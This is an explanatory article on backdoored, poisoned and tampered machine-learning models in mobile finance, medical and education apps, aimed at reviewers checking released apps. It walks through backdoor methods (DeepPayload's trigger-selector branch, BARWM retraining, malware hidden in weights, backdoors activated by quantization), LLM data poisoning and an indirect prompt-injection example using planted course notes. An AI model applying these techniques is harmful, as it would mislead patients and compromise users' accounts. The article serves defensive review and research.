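# Compromised AI models in financial, medical and educational apps: harms, rules and checks

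## What a compromised model is and where apps keep their models

A compromised model is a machine-learning model whose behaviour someone has changed without authorisation. They can do this by tampering with the data the model learned from, the file that stores it, the written instructions it receives or the documents it uses to answer. Apps use machine-learning models to recognise faces, read traffic signs, screen skin lesions, approve payments and mark school work, and in most of these uses someone acts on the answer without checking it.

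An app that checks moles is a simple and common example. A review of dermatology apps available in Europe counted 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer in its 2026 update, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026). The user photographs a mole, and the app shrinks the picture to a fixed size and turns it into numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, becomes 150,528 numbers. The model uses these numbers to calculate a score for each condition it covers. Ordinary program code then turns the scores into words, such as "possible melanoma" and advice to see a dermatologist. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models that run on phones, uses the same case to explain how such apps work.

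Most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, using numbers stored in the model, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model. A program runs the model on many labelled photographs, compares each output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the app only runs the model on new photographs, a step called inference. The model file stores the trained model's structure (which operation follows which) and its weights. According to Huang and colleagues, it also contains smaller items such as the list of labels. If someone swaps the labels "benign" and "malignant", the app gives wrong advice even though every weight is intact.

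In symbols, y = f(x, w), where x is the photograph as numbers, w the weights, f the structure and y the output.

### Altered, fooled, stolen and mistaken models

When a mole-checking app gives dangerous advice or its maker announces a security breach, any of four things may have happened, and they need different remedies.

Someone may have altered the model, so that f or w differs from what the developer meant to ship. A crude alteration makes the app wrong everywhere, and routine tests would probably catch it. A backdoor is harder to find because it is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase. A backdoored mole app might classify photographs normally unless there is a small blue dot beside the mole, and then call the mole benign. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) inserted backdoors into the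 models of real Android apps, including a skin cancer detector. Attackers can also use data poisoning, in which they insert false or crafted examples into the training data and the developer unknowingly trains the unwanted behaviour into the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in the model behind an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) with small changes and no retraining.

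An attacker may instead have fooled an intact model, leaving f and w exactly as approved but crafting x, for example by adding noise to the photograph that is too faint for a person to notice. Such an x is called an adversarial input. The literature uses the term inconsistently, and Li and colleagues apply it to any picture that carries a trigger, which presupposes an altered model. Limiting the term to inputs that fool an intact model is more useful for judging an app, because replacing the model file with a clean copy removes a backdoor but does not stop an adversarial input.

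A stolen model is one that somebody has copied. The app gives the same answers as before, and the immediate loss falls on the developer, who paid for the training.

Lastly, a model may make mistakes even though nobody has tampered with it. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, a 2026 study in JAMA Dermatology, compared three AI models with 652 physicians on images that included rare and atypical lesions. The models' mean accuracy in naming the condition was 56.7%, 66.3% and 72.2%, against 74.2% for physicians with more than ten years of experience. Such mistakes may harm a patient as much as an attack would, but the remedy is better training data or a narrower claim about what the app can do.

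Only the altered model is a failure of model integrity, which requires that the model in use is the one the responsible people approved and that the approved model contains no planted behaviour. Swapping the file on a phone violates the first requirement, and poisoning the training data before approval violates the second. A digital signature is a cryptographic proof of who issued a file and that it has not changed since. Checking the signature would expose a swapped file, but not a model poisoned before signing, because that file still matches its signature.

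The word "integrity" has a wider meaning in some official documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any attack that forces a system to perform against its purpose as an integrity violation, including adversarial inputs. It does not cover plain inaccuracy. A supplier who uses this definition can truthfully report integrity testing after testing only adversarial inputs, so it is worth asking what the supplier tested.

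The same care applies to an assurance requirement, which is a rule or standard requiring a supplier to show evidence that a product is safe or secure. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is good evidence about a model's unintended errors but very weak evidence that it has no backdoor. In the tests by Li and colleagues, adding a backdoor to five well-known image models reduced their accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 1.4%.

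Stealing a model doesn't compromise its integrity, but it can help an attacker do so later. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to a model's parameters may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify them. An attacker with a copy can experiment for as long as they like without the developer seeing. A face recognition model, for example, turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar inputs. The app compares the new embedding with the one stored for the owner. Anyone with a copy of the model and a photograph of the owner can compute the owner's embedding. Li and colleagues describe this calculation as the preparatory step for a backdoor in a face login.

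Research on protecting models still leans towards preventing theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned the model as intellectual property, compared with half of the proposed defences. Adversarial attacks made up roughly a third of the attack papers, but no defence paper in the review addressed them. When a supplier says its model is "protected", it may well mean that the model is hard to copy, which does not show that anyone would notice if it were replaced.

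### Models on the device and models on a server

An on-device model is stored and runs on the user's phone or vehicle. Otherwise, the app sends the input, such as a photograph, to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns the answer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues attribute the move towards local models in health and finance partly to regulation, which often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Local models also answer faster and work without a connection. However, the developer has to give the model file to every user, including any who want to attack it.

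| Where the model sits | Who can reach the file | Who can replace it | Whom one change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the app's package or storage | Anyone who installs the app on a device they control | The developer, through an update; an attacker, on a device they control | One device, unless the altered app or file spreads |
| In the operating system | The platform vendor; researchers with system images; anyone with deep control of a device | The platform vendor; an attacker who has broken the device's start-up protection | One device for a local change; all devices with the same file for a change at the vendor |
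| On a server | The operator's staff and suppliers; an intruder | The same people | Every user of the service at once |

Where an app's own model is stored depends on how it is delivered. Under Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, a developer can deliver the model with the app, just after installation, or when the app first needs it. In the last two cases the file goes into the app's internal storage, and in all three the model is updated together with the app. Google also lets developers send different variants of a model to different phones, so two people with the same version of an app may have different model files, and checking one phone does not cover the other.

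Not every app uses this system. Li and colleagues point out that some apps fetch a model over the network themselves, or keep it in external storage where another app on the phone may find it. Their experiment used repackaging, which means taking an app apart, changing a component and rebuilding the app so it can be installed. The rebuilt app no longer carries the original developer's signature, and some apps check for that signature when they start and won't run without it.

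Many apps use a model supplied by the operating system instead of including their own. Google's small language model for phones runs inside an Android system service. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, this service, rather than the app, distributes and updates the model. A developer who relies on it has no model file to protect but can't control when the model changes.

Outside researchers have documented Apple's practice better. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on a single test device. Apple delivers such models inside the system volume, as trial variants independent of the system image, and as downloads stored outside the system volume. The system volume is read-only, and the device verifies a cryptographic seal on it at start-up. The researchers observed no further check when the system loads a model. On a virtual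 iPhone whose protections they had removed, they changed 16 bytes in one weight file, and the model's answer flipped for seven of eight test inputs. An attacker would need control of the start-up process to do the same to an ordinary iPhone, but the result shows that protection against such changes depends almost entirely on the seal. Apple also reuses files across products. All 22 iPad models that the researchers compared in one file format were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone versions, so a flaw in one of these files affects both products.

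When a model runs on a server, users don't have the file and outsiders can normally only send inputs and read the answers, but the people who run the server can change how the model behaves. In May 2025 an employee of xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up South African racial politics in its public replies, as Newsday (2025) reported from the company's account. The change didn't require altering the model's weights, and it reached everyone who used the bot on the social network X. xAI had also blamed an unapproved change to the instructions for another episode that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). People noticed the May change because the replies were so plainly off the subject. A slight shift in how a server model grades moles or loan applications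 would be much harder to spot.

Server operators also have to decide which requests to trust. Google advises developers to protect their cloud models with attestation, which is evidence from a device's hardware or operating system about what software the device is running. Attestation helps a server refuse requests from a rebuilt app.

Products increasingly use both arrangements. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O* (Shi, 2026) describes a Google tool that lets an app prefer the model on the phone, prefer the one in the cloud, or use only one of them. If an app uses either "prefer" setting, there are two models to examine, and the user may have no way to tell which one produced a given answer.

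### Who attacks, and who relies on the answer

Huang and colleagues divide attackers by what they control. An input-level attacker controls only the data that goes into the model. A model-level attacker can copy or change the model file. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the running process, for instance by reading a model from the phone's memory after the app has decrypted it. A backdoor usually requires both model-level and input-level control, since someone has to alter the model and someone has to present the trigger.

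The survey also ranks these attacks by how practical they are. Huang and colleagues consider control of the input a strong assumption, because users usually take their own photographs. They regard model-level attacks as often more practical, since anyone can install the app and take it apart. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own device and much harder on somebody else's. This ranking fits the mole app well, but it seems less convincing where an attacker can control what the camera captures. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign without going near the car, and the person trying to log in with their face may be the attacker.

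Being able to change a model does not necessarily mean being able to harm someone with it. That also depends on whose device runs the altered model and who acts on its output.

A man who alters the mole app on his own phone and follows its advice puts only himself at risk. To harm another patient, he must get the altered model onto that patient's phone, perhaps by persuading the patient to install a rebuilt app, tampering with a download or breaking into the developer's release process. Each of these is an additional attack with its own obstacles. Li and colleagues and Agyemang and colleagues experimented on apps and devices they controlled, so their results are strong evidence that the alteration works but much weaker evidence that an altered model would reach other people's phones.

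An altered model on an attacker's own phone can harm other people when someone else relies on what the phone reports. If a bank accepts the phone's report that a face matched, the altered model may be enough to open another person's account without the victim installing anything. A school that accepts a mark calculated on a pupil's tablet is exposed in the same way. If the bank or school runs the model on its own server, the attacker has to get into that server or find an input that fools an intact model.

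## How an attacker can change a model

A developer usually collects training data, starts from a model that somebody else trained, compresses the result, packs it into an app and sends out updates. An attacker can change the model at any of these steps. Changes made early reach every user and need no access to the app or the phone. Later changes are easier to make on a single phone but much harder to spread.

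### Training data and training code

Data poisoning often requires the least access, because much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, or from outside contractors. To plant a backdoor, the attacker supplies examples that pair a trigger with the answer they want, and the model learns this pairing like any other pattern.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as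 the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had stated the amount of poison as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of a very large collection is more than one attacker could plausibly supply.

Gibberish is conspicuous, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it easily during training. It is less certain that 250 documents could plant something subtle. But the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In another test, further training on clean text weakened a planted habit of switching from English to German, but only slowly. Fine-tuning someone else's model on clean data may therefore not remove a backdoor.

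An attacker can also change a model through its training program. The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) treats control of the source code as a separate attacker capability, since training programs use third-party libraries and some developers outsource all of the training. In federated learning, many participants train one model together. Each computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. A malicious participant can send a harmful update without touching anyone else's data.

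### Downloaded models

Few app developers train a model from scratch. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from Android apps and found that most were adapted from MobileNet, a family of small image models. Developers can download such models from public sharing sites, and an attacker can upload one that already contains a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems, but the attack works only if the developer chooses that model.

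Testing a downloaded model before using it may not be enough, because most developers then compress the model to fit on a phone, and compression can activate behaviour that was dormant in the version they tested.

### The released app and the phone

An attacker can repackage a released app to replace its model, or to make the app give wrong answers without changing the model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that inserts code into the steps that resize, rotate or rescale a picture before the model receives it. The model performs worse even though its file is unchanged, so a reviewer who checks only the file would miss the inserted code.

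An attacker may also intercept a model as the app downloads it, or use a malicious app on the same phone to replace a model file kept in external storage, as Li and colleagues note. Neither attack changes the app's own package, so its signature remains valid and the app has to check the model separately. Replacing a file in the app's internal storage is harder because the operating system keeps other apps out. The attacker would normally need deep control of the phone, which the phone's owner may well have.

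Developers usually ship phone models in a form that can run but not learn, but this offers little protection against editing. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) reports a tool that automatically converted 92.6% of 244 models in TFLite, Google's phone format, back into a form suitable for the calculations used in training.

### Instructions and documents for language models

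An app usually assembles a language model's input text from the developer's instructions, any passages retrieved from a document collection, and the user's question. In the notation y = f(x, w), all of this text is part of x. Someone who rewrites the instructions or plants a passage in the documents can change the answers while f and w remain as approved.

Suppose a homework app looks up passages in a shared folder of course notes. If a pupil adds a note telling the model to accept every answer, the model may treat that note as an instruction when the app retrieves it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the app. Changing the developer's instructions requires access to the server or the app package, but changing a document may only require permission to edit a source the app consults, such as a public web page.

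A model that can act as well as answer can do more harm. Huang and colleagues warn that misleading content from other apps, tools or sensors could lead a phone assistant to leak private data or carry out unauthorised operations, again without any change to the model file. They also note that research on phone models has concentrated on image classification. There is much less evidence about language models on phones than about the image attacks described below.

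### DeepPayload: adding a branch to a finished model

The best-known early backdoor methods required the attacker to train the model, and some also required access to the training data. This made them poorly suited to attacking apps already on the market. DeepPayload, a 2021 method by Li and colleagues, adds a backdoor to the finished model file without training the model or using its training data.

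The method adds two parts beside the original model. The first is a trigger detector, a small neural network that estimates the probability that the trigger appears in the picture. It has about 30,600 weights, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest model the researchers attacked. The second is a selector that chooses between the original model's answer and one the attacker fixed in advance.

Ordinary program code could make this choice with an "if" statement. A neural network has no such statement, because it performs the same arithmetic on every input. The selector therefore makes the choice by multiplying and adding:

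y = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Here b is the original model's answer, a is the attacker's answer and y is what the app receives. The value of m is 1 if the detector's score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a mole app gives two scores, one for "benign" and one for "melanoma". The attacker has set a = (0.99, 0.01). A patient photographs a melanoma, and the original model correctly computes b = (0.08, 0.92).

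- Without the trigger, the detector's score might be 0.03, so m = 0. Then y = 0 × (0.99, 0.01) + 1 × (0.08, 0.92) = (0.08, 0.92), and the app warns the patient.
- With the trigger, the score might be 0.97, so m = 1. Then y = 1 × (0.99, 0.01) + 0 × (0.08, 0.92) = (0.99, 0.01), and the app reports a benign mole.

The original model computes the right answer in both cases, but the selector discards it in the second. The attacker leaves the original weights unchanged but alters the structure, f, by adding a path from input to output.

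The backdoor works only as well as its detector. To test the detector, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take photographs indoors, outdoors and of faces, some with a trigger in view and some without. The best of the three triggers was an alert icon shown on a phone screen. The published percentages correspond to 84 photographs with the icon, of which the detector found 75, and 86 without it, of which the detector wrongly flagged two. These counts give three different measures:

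- Precision is the share of alarms that were correct: 75 of 77, or 97.4%.
- Recall is the share of triggers that the detector found: 75 of 84, or 89.3%.
- Accuracy is the share of all photographs that it judged correctly: 159 of 170, or 93.5%.

The paper's abstract gives 93.5% as the rate at which the backdoor "can be triggered", but that figure is the accuracy, which includes the 84 photographs in which the detector correctly found no trigger. Recall is a better measure of how often a trigger works, and it was 73.2% for a face mask and only 58.1% for a handwritten letter "T". A recall of 58% may be enough for an attacker standing in front of a camera, who can move the trigger and try again, but it is a more serious limitation for someone who leaves a sticker on a road sign and walks away.

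When the researchers added the backdoor to five image models, each picture took less than 2 milliseconds longer to process, measured on a server rather than a phone. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary pictures fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes wrongly registered a trigger and the selector replaced a correct answer. For the smallest model, a fall of 1.1 points from 65.3% implies that roughly 1.7% of ordinary pictures set off the detector. Few testers would be alarmed by so small a loss, but they could look for a pattern in the mistakes, since all of them produce the attacker's chosen answer.

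In a later comparison, Wei and colleagues built their own version of DeepPayload, and the accuracy of two larger models fell by 35 to 37 points. They suggest that deeper models may be more sensitive to the added parts, but this seems doubtful because those parts run beside the original model and don't interfere with its calculations. For accuracy to fall that far, the detector must have raised false alarms on about 54% of ordinary pictures. The two larger models commonly use a different numerical scale for pictures than the smaller ones do, which may have caused the false alarms. Whatever the cause, an attacker who gets such a detail wrong produces a backdoor that basic testing would expose.

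### Methods that change the weights

Anyone who compares the model's structure with the original can easily see DeepPayload's extra branch. Wei and colleagues designed BARWM to avoid this. They rebuild the phone model as a trainable copy, retrain it on pictures that include poisoned examples, and convert it back. This changes the model's weights but not its structure.

BARWM's trigger is also harder to see. A separate neural network hides a short piece of text in each picture by faintly altering the picture. These changes differ from picture to picture, so a defender can't search for one common mark, such as a sticker.

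On 11 models from real apps, including ones for retinal disease, traffic signs and banknotes, BARWM's trigger worked 96.4% of the time on average, compared with 83.9% for DeepPayload's. The comparison somewhat favours BARWM because Wei and colleagues tested DeepPayload with the handwritten "T", which had the lowest recall in the original experiments. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 91.2% to 91.15%, but the researchers had collected the pictures themselves, and they suggest that retraining on such pictures may have improved some of the models. On four standard models, BARWM reduced accuracy by 2.7 to 8.8 percentage points, which a developer who reran the original tests would probably notice.

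TYPHON, published in 2026, changes selected weights directly, without any training. According to Huang and colleagues, it can make a model generally worse or plant a backdoor, while leaving its performance on ordinary inputs largely intact. The main difficulty is finding the few weights that matter among millions. Their description includes no success rates, so TYPHON is hard to compare with the other methods.

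A defensive tool provides better evidence that this type of edit works on released models. *THEMIS*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, embeds hidden ownership marks in models already on users' devices so that a developer can recognise a stolen copy. The tool succeeded on 327 of 403 apps, according to Huang and colleagues' survey, but could reduce accuracy by up to 12.76% when information about the labels was missing.

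### MalModel: using the weights as a hiding place

*MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) hides ordinary malicious software in the weights of image models. The last digits of a weight have very little effect on the model's answers, so an attacker can overwrite them with other data. The attack also adds a trigger detector like DeepPayload's. When the trigger appears, altered code in the app extracts the hidden program and runs it. The model's answer stays the same, and the harm comes from what the program does, such as copying text messages or taking screenshots.

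Hua and colleagues hid a 2.09 MB program in a 4.73 MB model, which lowered its accuracy by 0.35 points. A small model can hold only so much, and hiding a 9.63 MB program in one 13.9 MB model reduced its accuracy from 65.3% to 0.1%. The method worked on 24 of 58 real apps, and none of the roughly 60 antivirus engines tested flagged the altered apps.

MalModel leaves more traces than the other methods. The attacker must change the app's code as well as its model, and extracting the program slows the app's start. Loading time for the 4.73 MB model rose from 44 to 726 milliseconds. A user might not notice the delay, but a developer comparing two versions of the app could.

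### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers compress models to make them smaller and faster on a phone. A common technique is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer digits. An attacker can plan for the rounding errors.

As a simplified example, suppose the difference between two weights determines how strongly the model reacts to a trigger. If the weights are 11.4 and 11.6, the difference is 0.2, too small to affect the answer. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 11 and 12, a difference of 1. The reaction is now five times as strong, which may be enough to change the answer. A real attack spreads this effect over a great many weights.

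In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in three types of image model. Before compression, the models behaved normally even when the trigger was present, and four detection methods found no backdoor. After standard conversion to 8-bit numbers with Google's TFLite tools, the trigger worked almost every time. Google's team confirmed that adjusting TFLite would not solve the problem, because rounding itself causes it. Ma and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before conversion could remove the backdoor, since the attack depends on precise weight values.

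Other researchers have obtained similar results with different forms of compression:

- In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), triggers worked on 9% to 29% of test pictures before conversion to 4-bit numbers and on 96% to 100% afterwards.
- Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked GGUF, a family of compressed formats that people often use to run language models on their own computers. In one test, compression brought out a tendency to write insecure program code, with a difference of 88.7 percentage points.
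- *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes language models that misbehave only after the user prunes them, which means removing weights that seem unimportant.
- *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) covers compilation, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. The planted triggers worked every time after compilation. The researchers could also derive triggers for 31 of 100 real-world models in which nobody had planted one.

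These results are a strong reason to test the exact file that users will receive, because a model approved before conversion may behave differently afterwards. Testing that file still doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be found. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, two of the four detection methods missed the backdoor even after compression had activated it.

### What a reviewer could notice

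| Method | What the attacker changes | What stays the same | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | The structure, by adding a detector and a selector | The original weights | An extra path from input to output; rare errors that all give the same answer |
| BARWM | The weights, through retraining | The structure | A file that differs from the approved one; sometimes lower accuracy |
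| TYPHON | Selected weights | The structure and most behaviour | A file that differs from the approved one |
| MalModel | The last digits of many weights, the structure and the app's code | The model's answers | An extra path, altered app code and a slower start |
| Compression backdoor | The weights, before the developer converts the model | Normal behaviour until conversion | Different answers before and after conversion when the trigger is present |

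If an attacker uses one of the first four methods on a released app, comparing the model file with the approved copy will reveal the change, even if it affects only a few weights. Neither this comparison nor a signature check detects anything planted before approval, including every compression backdoor.

### Which attacks assume unrealistic access

Huang and colleagues classify DeepPayload, BARWM, MalModel and compression backdoors as attacks that require control of both the model and the input. They consider control of the input hard to obtain. TYPHON requires control of only the model.

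Their doubts about input control seem justified for BARWM. Its trigger is a set of faint changes to a digital picture, so the attacker would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model, or get the user to photograph a specially prepared image. The reported experiments used digital pictures and didn't test whether photographing a prepared image would work.

The argument is weaker for triggers that occur naturally. Hua and colleagues trained MalModel detectors to respond to motion blur and reflections, which appear in ordinary photographs. Users could activate the backdoor themselves, without the attacker controlling what they photograph. The attacker could not choose when this happens, but that might not matter to them.

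Compression backdoors fit the classification poorly for a different reason. The attacker acts before the app exists and needs no access to any phone. The difficult step is getting a developer to adopt the model, and none of these experiments measured how often developers would do so. If one did, its normal release process would deliver the compromised model to every user.

TYPHON's apparent advantage also calls for some caution, because Yujin Huang is the first author of both the survey and the TYPHON paper, and the survey doesn't report any independent test of the method. An attacker using TYPHON may not need to present a trigger, but the altered file still has to reach someone else's phone, as it does with DeepPayload.

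## Checking whether a released app is exposed

Whether any of these attacks threatens a particular app depends on which models the app uses, what their answers decide, and whether the app would notice if someone replaced one. A reviewer can find this out by making an inventory of every model in the app. Here is one for an invented mole-checking app:

| Model | What it decides | Where it came from | How it changes | Would the app notice a replacement? |
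|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo checker | Whether a photograph is clear enough to use | A public model that the developer retrained | With each app update | Yes, if someone rebuilds the app, because the app checks its own signature |
| Lesion classifier | Whether to advise a visit to a dermatologist | The developer's own training | Through a separate download | No, the app loads whatever file it finds |
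| Face login | Who can open the saved photographs | A vendor's component | When the vendor releases a new version | Unknown until the vendor answers |
| Text model on a server | How the app explains the result | A cloud provider | At any time, without an app update | No, only the operator could check |

The lesion classifier needs the most attention, because the app would accept a replacement file and a wrong answer could keep someone from seeing a doctor. Small supporting models, such as the photo checker, are also worth listing. An altered photo checker could reject clear photographs of melanomas, and the classifier would never receive them.

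### Finding every model

Searching an app for familiar file names will miss some models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear convention for naming model files. Some used general file endings such as ".bin" or ".dat", and others used none. They also built a scanner that looked for machine-learning software as well as model files. It still missed 30 of 219 apps known to use models, because those apps relied on less common software. If a scan finds nothing, the reviewer should still ask the developer for a list of the app's models.

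A model may also be missing from the app's package because the app downloads it later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and concluded that these apps must fetch their models while running. To find such models, a reviewer has to install the app, use its features and then look at what it has stored.

A reviewer may not be able to get a released app to run its model. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) couldn't do this for some apps because they required a phone number from a particular country or, for banking apps, a local bank account. A reviewer of a finance app will probably need a test account from the bank.

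Some models belong to the operating system, so a reviewer who searches only the app's own files will miss them. For example, Google Messages blurs pictures that may contain nudity by using SafetyCore, an Android system service introduced in November 2024. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model among files that the service had downloaded, stored in a common format that they could read.

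The inventory should cover servers too. Sun and colleagues identified 182 apps that used models both on the phone and on a server. They could recognise only the online services of Google, Amazon and Baidu, so the true number is probably higher.

### Tracing where a model came from

Many developers buy a finished component from a vendor instead of training a model. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model in 81 apps. Judging by its file name, the model checks for liveness, meaning whether the camera sees a live person or a photograph. If someone compromised such a model at the vendor, the vendor's normal updates could carry it to dozens of apps whose developers had done nothing wrong.

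The developer may know little about a purchased component. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a finance app with more than 100,000 installs that lets users log in with their faces. The app passes each picture to a vendor's software, which checks a licence file before loading its models. The licence check establishes that the app may use the software, but not that the model is the one the vendor supplied. A developer who mentions "verification" may mean only the licence check, so the reviewer should ask what the software verifies.

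For each model, the reviewer should also ask the developer exactly which version they approved and request a copy of that file. Without a copy, nobody can later tell whether a model found on a user's phone is the approved one.

### Testing whether the app would notice

The most direct test is to swap the app's model for a harmless one that gives recognisably different answers. A reviewer can do this with the developer's agreement. If the app runs and shows those answers, it has not detected the change.

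If the app refuses to run, the reviewer needs to find out whether it detected the new model or only that someone rebuilt the package. A check on the package wouldn't protect a downloaded model, so the reviewer should test each way a model can reach the app.

A check can also be useless if the app ignores the result. The developer of a medical app, for instance, should be able to explain whether a failed check stops the analysis, restores the approved model or only adds a line to a log.

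### How many released apps accepted an altered model

Li and colleagues ran a large-scale test like this in their study of DeepPayload, the method that adds a backdoor to a finished model. They collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play. These included the 20,000 most popular apps, the 2,000 most popular in each category, and 1,871 that appeared in searches for terms such as "AI" and "classifier". They found 116 apps that used Google's TensorFlow or TFLite software and had a model in the package.

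This is only 0.27% of the apps Li and colleagues collected, but it is a poor estimate of how many apps use models because they excluded models in other formats and models that apps download later. Sun and colleagues looked for more formats and found models in 1.4% of their Google Play apps, although they chose their sample differently.

An automated process took each of the 116 apps apart, added a backdoor to its model and rebuilt the app. It succeeded with 54 apps (46.6%), meaning that someone could use the rebuilt app normally without it crashing. The researchers showed examples of wrong answers from three apps, including one that helps visually impaired people to recognise cash. When a handwritten sign on a 20-euro note triggered the backdoor, that app identified the note as 500 Hungarian forints. The researchers didn't report how reliably the trigger worked in each of the 54 apps.

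The process failed with the other 62 apps for four reasons:

- 34 apps blocked repackaging, for example by crashing if the package no longer had the developer's signature.
- 18 apps had models that the tool couldn't read, possibly because of a custom format or an unfamiliar software version.
- 8 apps had models that didn't take colour images as input. Some of these handled speech or text.
- 2 apps converted images into a type of number that the backdoor couldn't process.

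Li and colleagues regard only the first of these as real protection, since an attacker could improve the tool to deal with the other 28 apps. If all 28 then failed to detect the change, the total would rise to 82 of 116, or 71%. This is probably too high, because some of the 28 might also have blocked repackaging. The researchers couldn't test this because the tool couldn't alter those apps' models. Of the 88 apps whose models it could alter, 34 blocked repackaging and 54 didn't. If the same proportion held for the remaining 28, the total would be about 71 apps, or 61%.

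The altered apps included the following:

| Google Play category | Altered apps | Examples | Most downloads for one app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 7 | Payment, credit card and bank apps | More than 100 million |
| Medical | 4 | Diabetic eye screening, confirming that a patient has taken medication | More than 1,000 |
| Health and fitness | 2 | Skin cancer detection | More than 5,000 |
| Education | 7 | Insect study, drawing lessons, a career-fair helper | More than 100,000 |
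| Auto and vehicles | 2 | Traffic-sign detection | More than 1,000 |

The finance apps were by far the most widely used of these, and six of the seven had at least 100,000 downloads. The medical apps performed more obviously dangerous tasks but had few users. None of the education apps' descriptions mentions marking school work, so the survey provides little evidence about that use.

The descriptions also leave out what the model does in each app. A model in a payment app might approve a login or only read the number on a bank card, so the number of downloads alone doesn't show how many people an altered model could seriously harm. The researchers do say that models in the popular apps typically had important roles, such as face authentication and filtering adult content.

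Li and colleagues reported the problem to the developers. They also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged none of them. They had expected this because most antivirus programs look for suspicious code, and the attack doesn't change any code. A clean antivirus result is therefore very weak evidence that an app's model is intact.

A victim would usually still have to install the rebuilt app, and the researchers didn't test whether an app store would accept one or whether users would install it. Their results are good evidence that many apps lacked a check, but they don't show that the users of 54 apps were in immediate danger. The results are several years old, and developers may have added checks or removed the models since, so a reviewer should test the current version.

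### What surveys of model protection measure

Most other surveys examine whether outsiders can read or copy a model. Their figures are often larger, but they answer a different question.

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unprotected. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The researchers suggest that developers in the Chinese market were more aware of the risk or faced more theft.

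In this survey, "protected" meant encrypted, so an app could count as protected and still accept a different file. A developer may also leave a model readable but check its signature every time the app starts. Sun and colleagues would have counted that model as unprotected, even though the app would detect a replacement. The 41% figure therefore measures past exposure to copying, not how many apps would have accepted an altered model.

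Nayan and colleagues repeated the survey with about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, of which 48.8% were unprotected. Many apps contained identical models. Counting each model once left about 3,000, of which 33.8% were unprotected. The difference suggests that developers reused unprotected models more often than protected ones.

The 48.8% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 41%, because the first is a share of models and the second a share of apps. The corresponding figure from Sun and colleagues is 65% (4,254 unprotected models out of 6,522), although their text gives 77%. The two studies also drew on different app stores. They don't establish that protection has improved, and Nayan and colleagues report that the share of models they could extract rose over the four years they covered.

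Their study also shows that published attacks can be difficult to repeat. Sun and colleagues had reported extracting models from 66% of the apps that used encryption, by copying each model from the phone's memory after the app had decrypted it. Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and recovered none that was complete and useful. Some apps resisted inspection, others never ran the model, and the tool had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles would slow an attacker, but most aren't deliberate protections, and a more determined attacker might overcome them.

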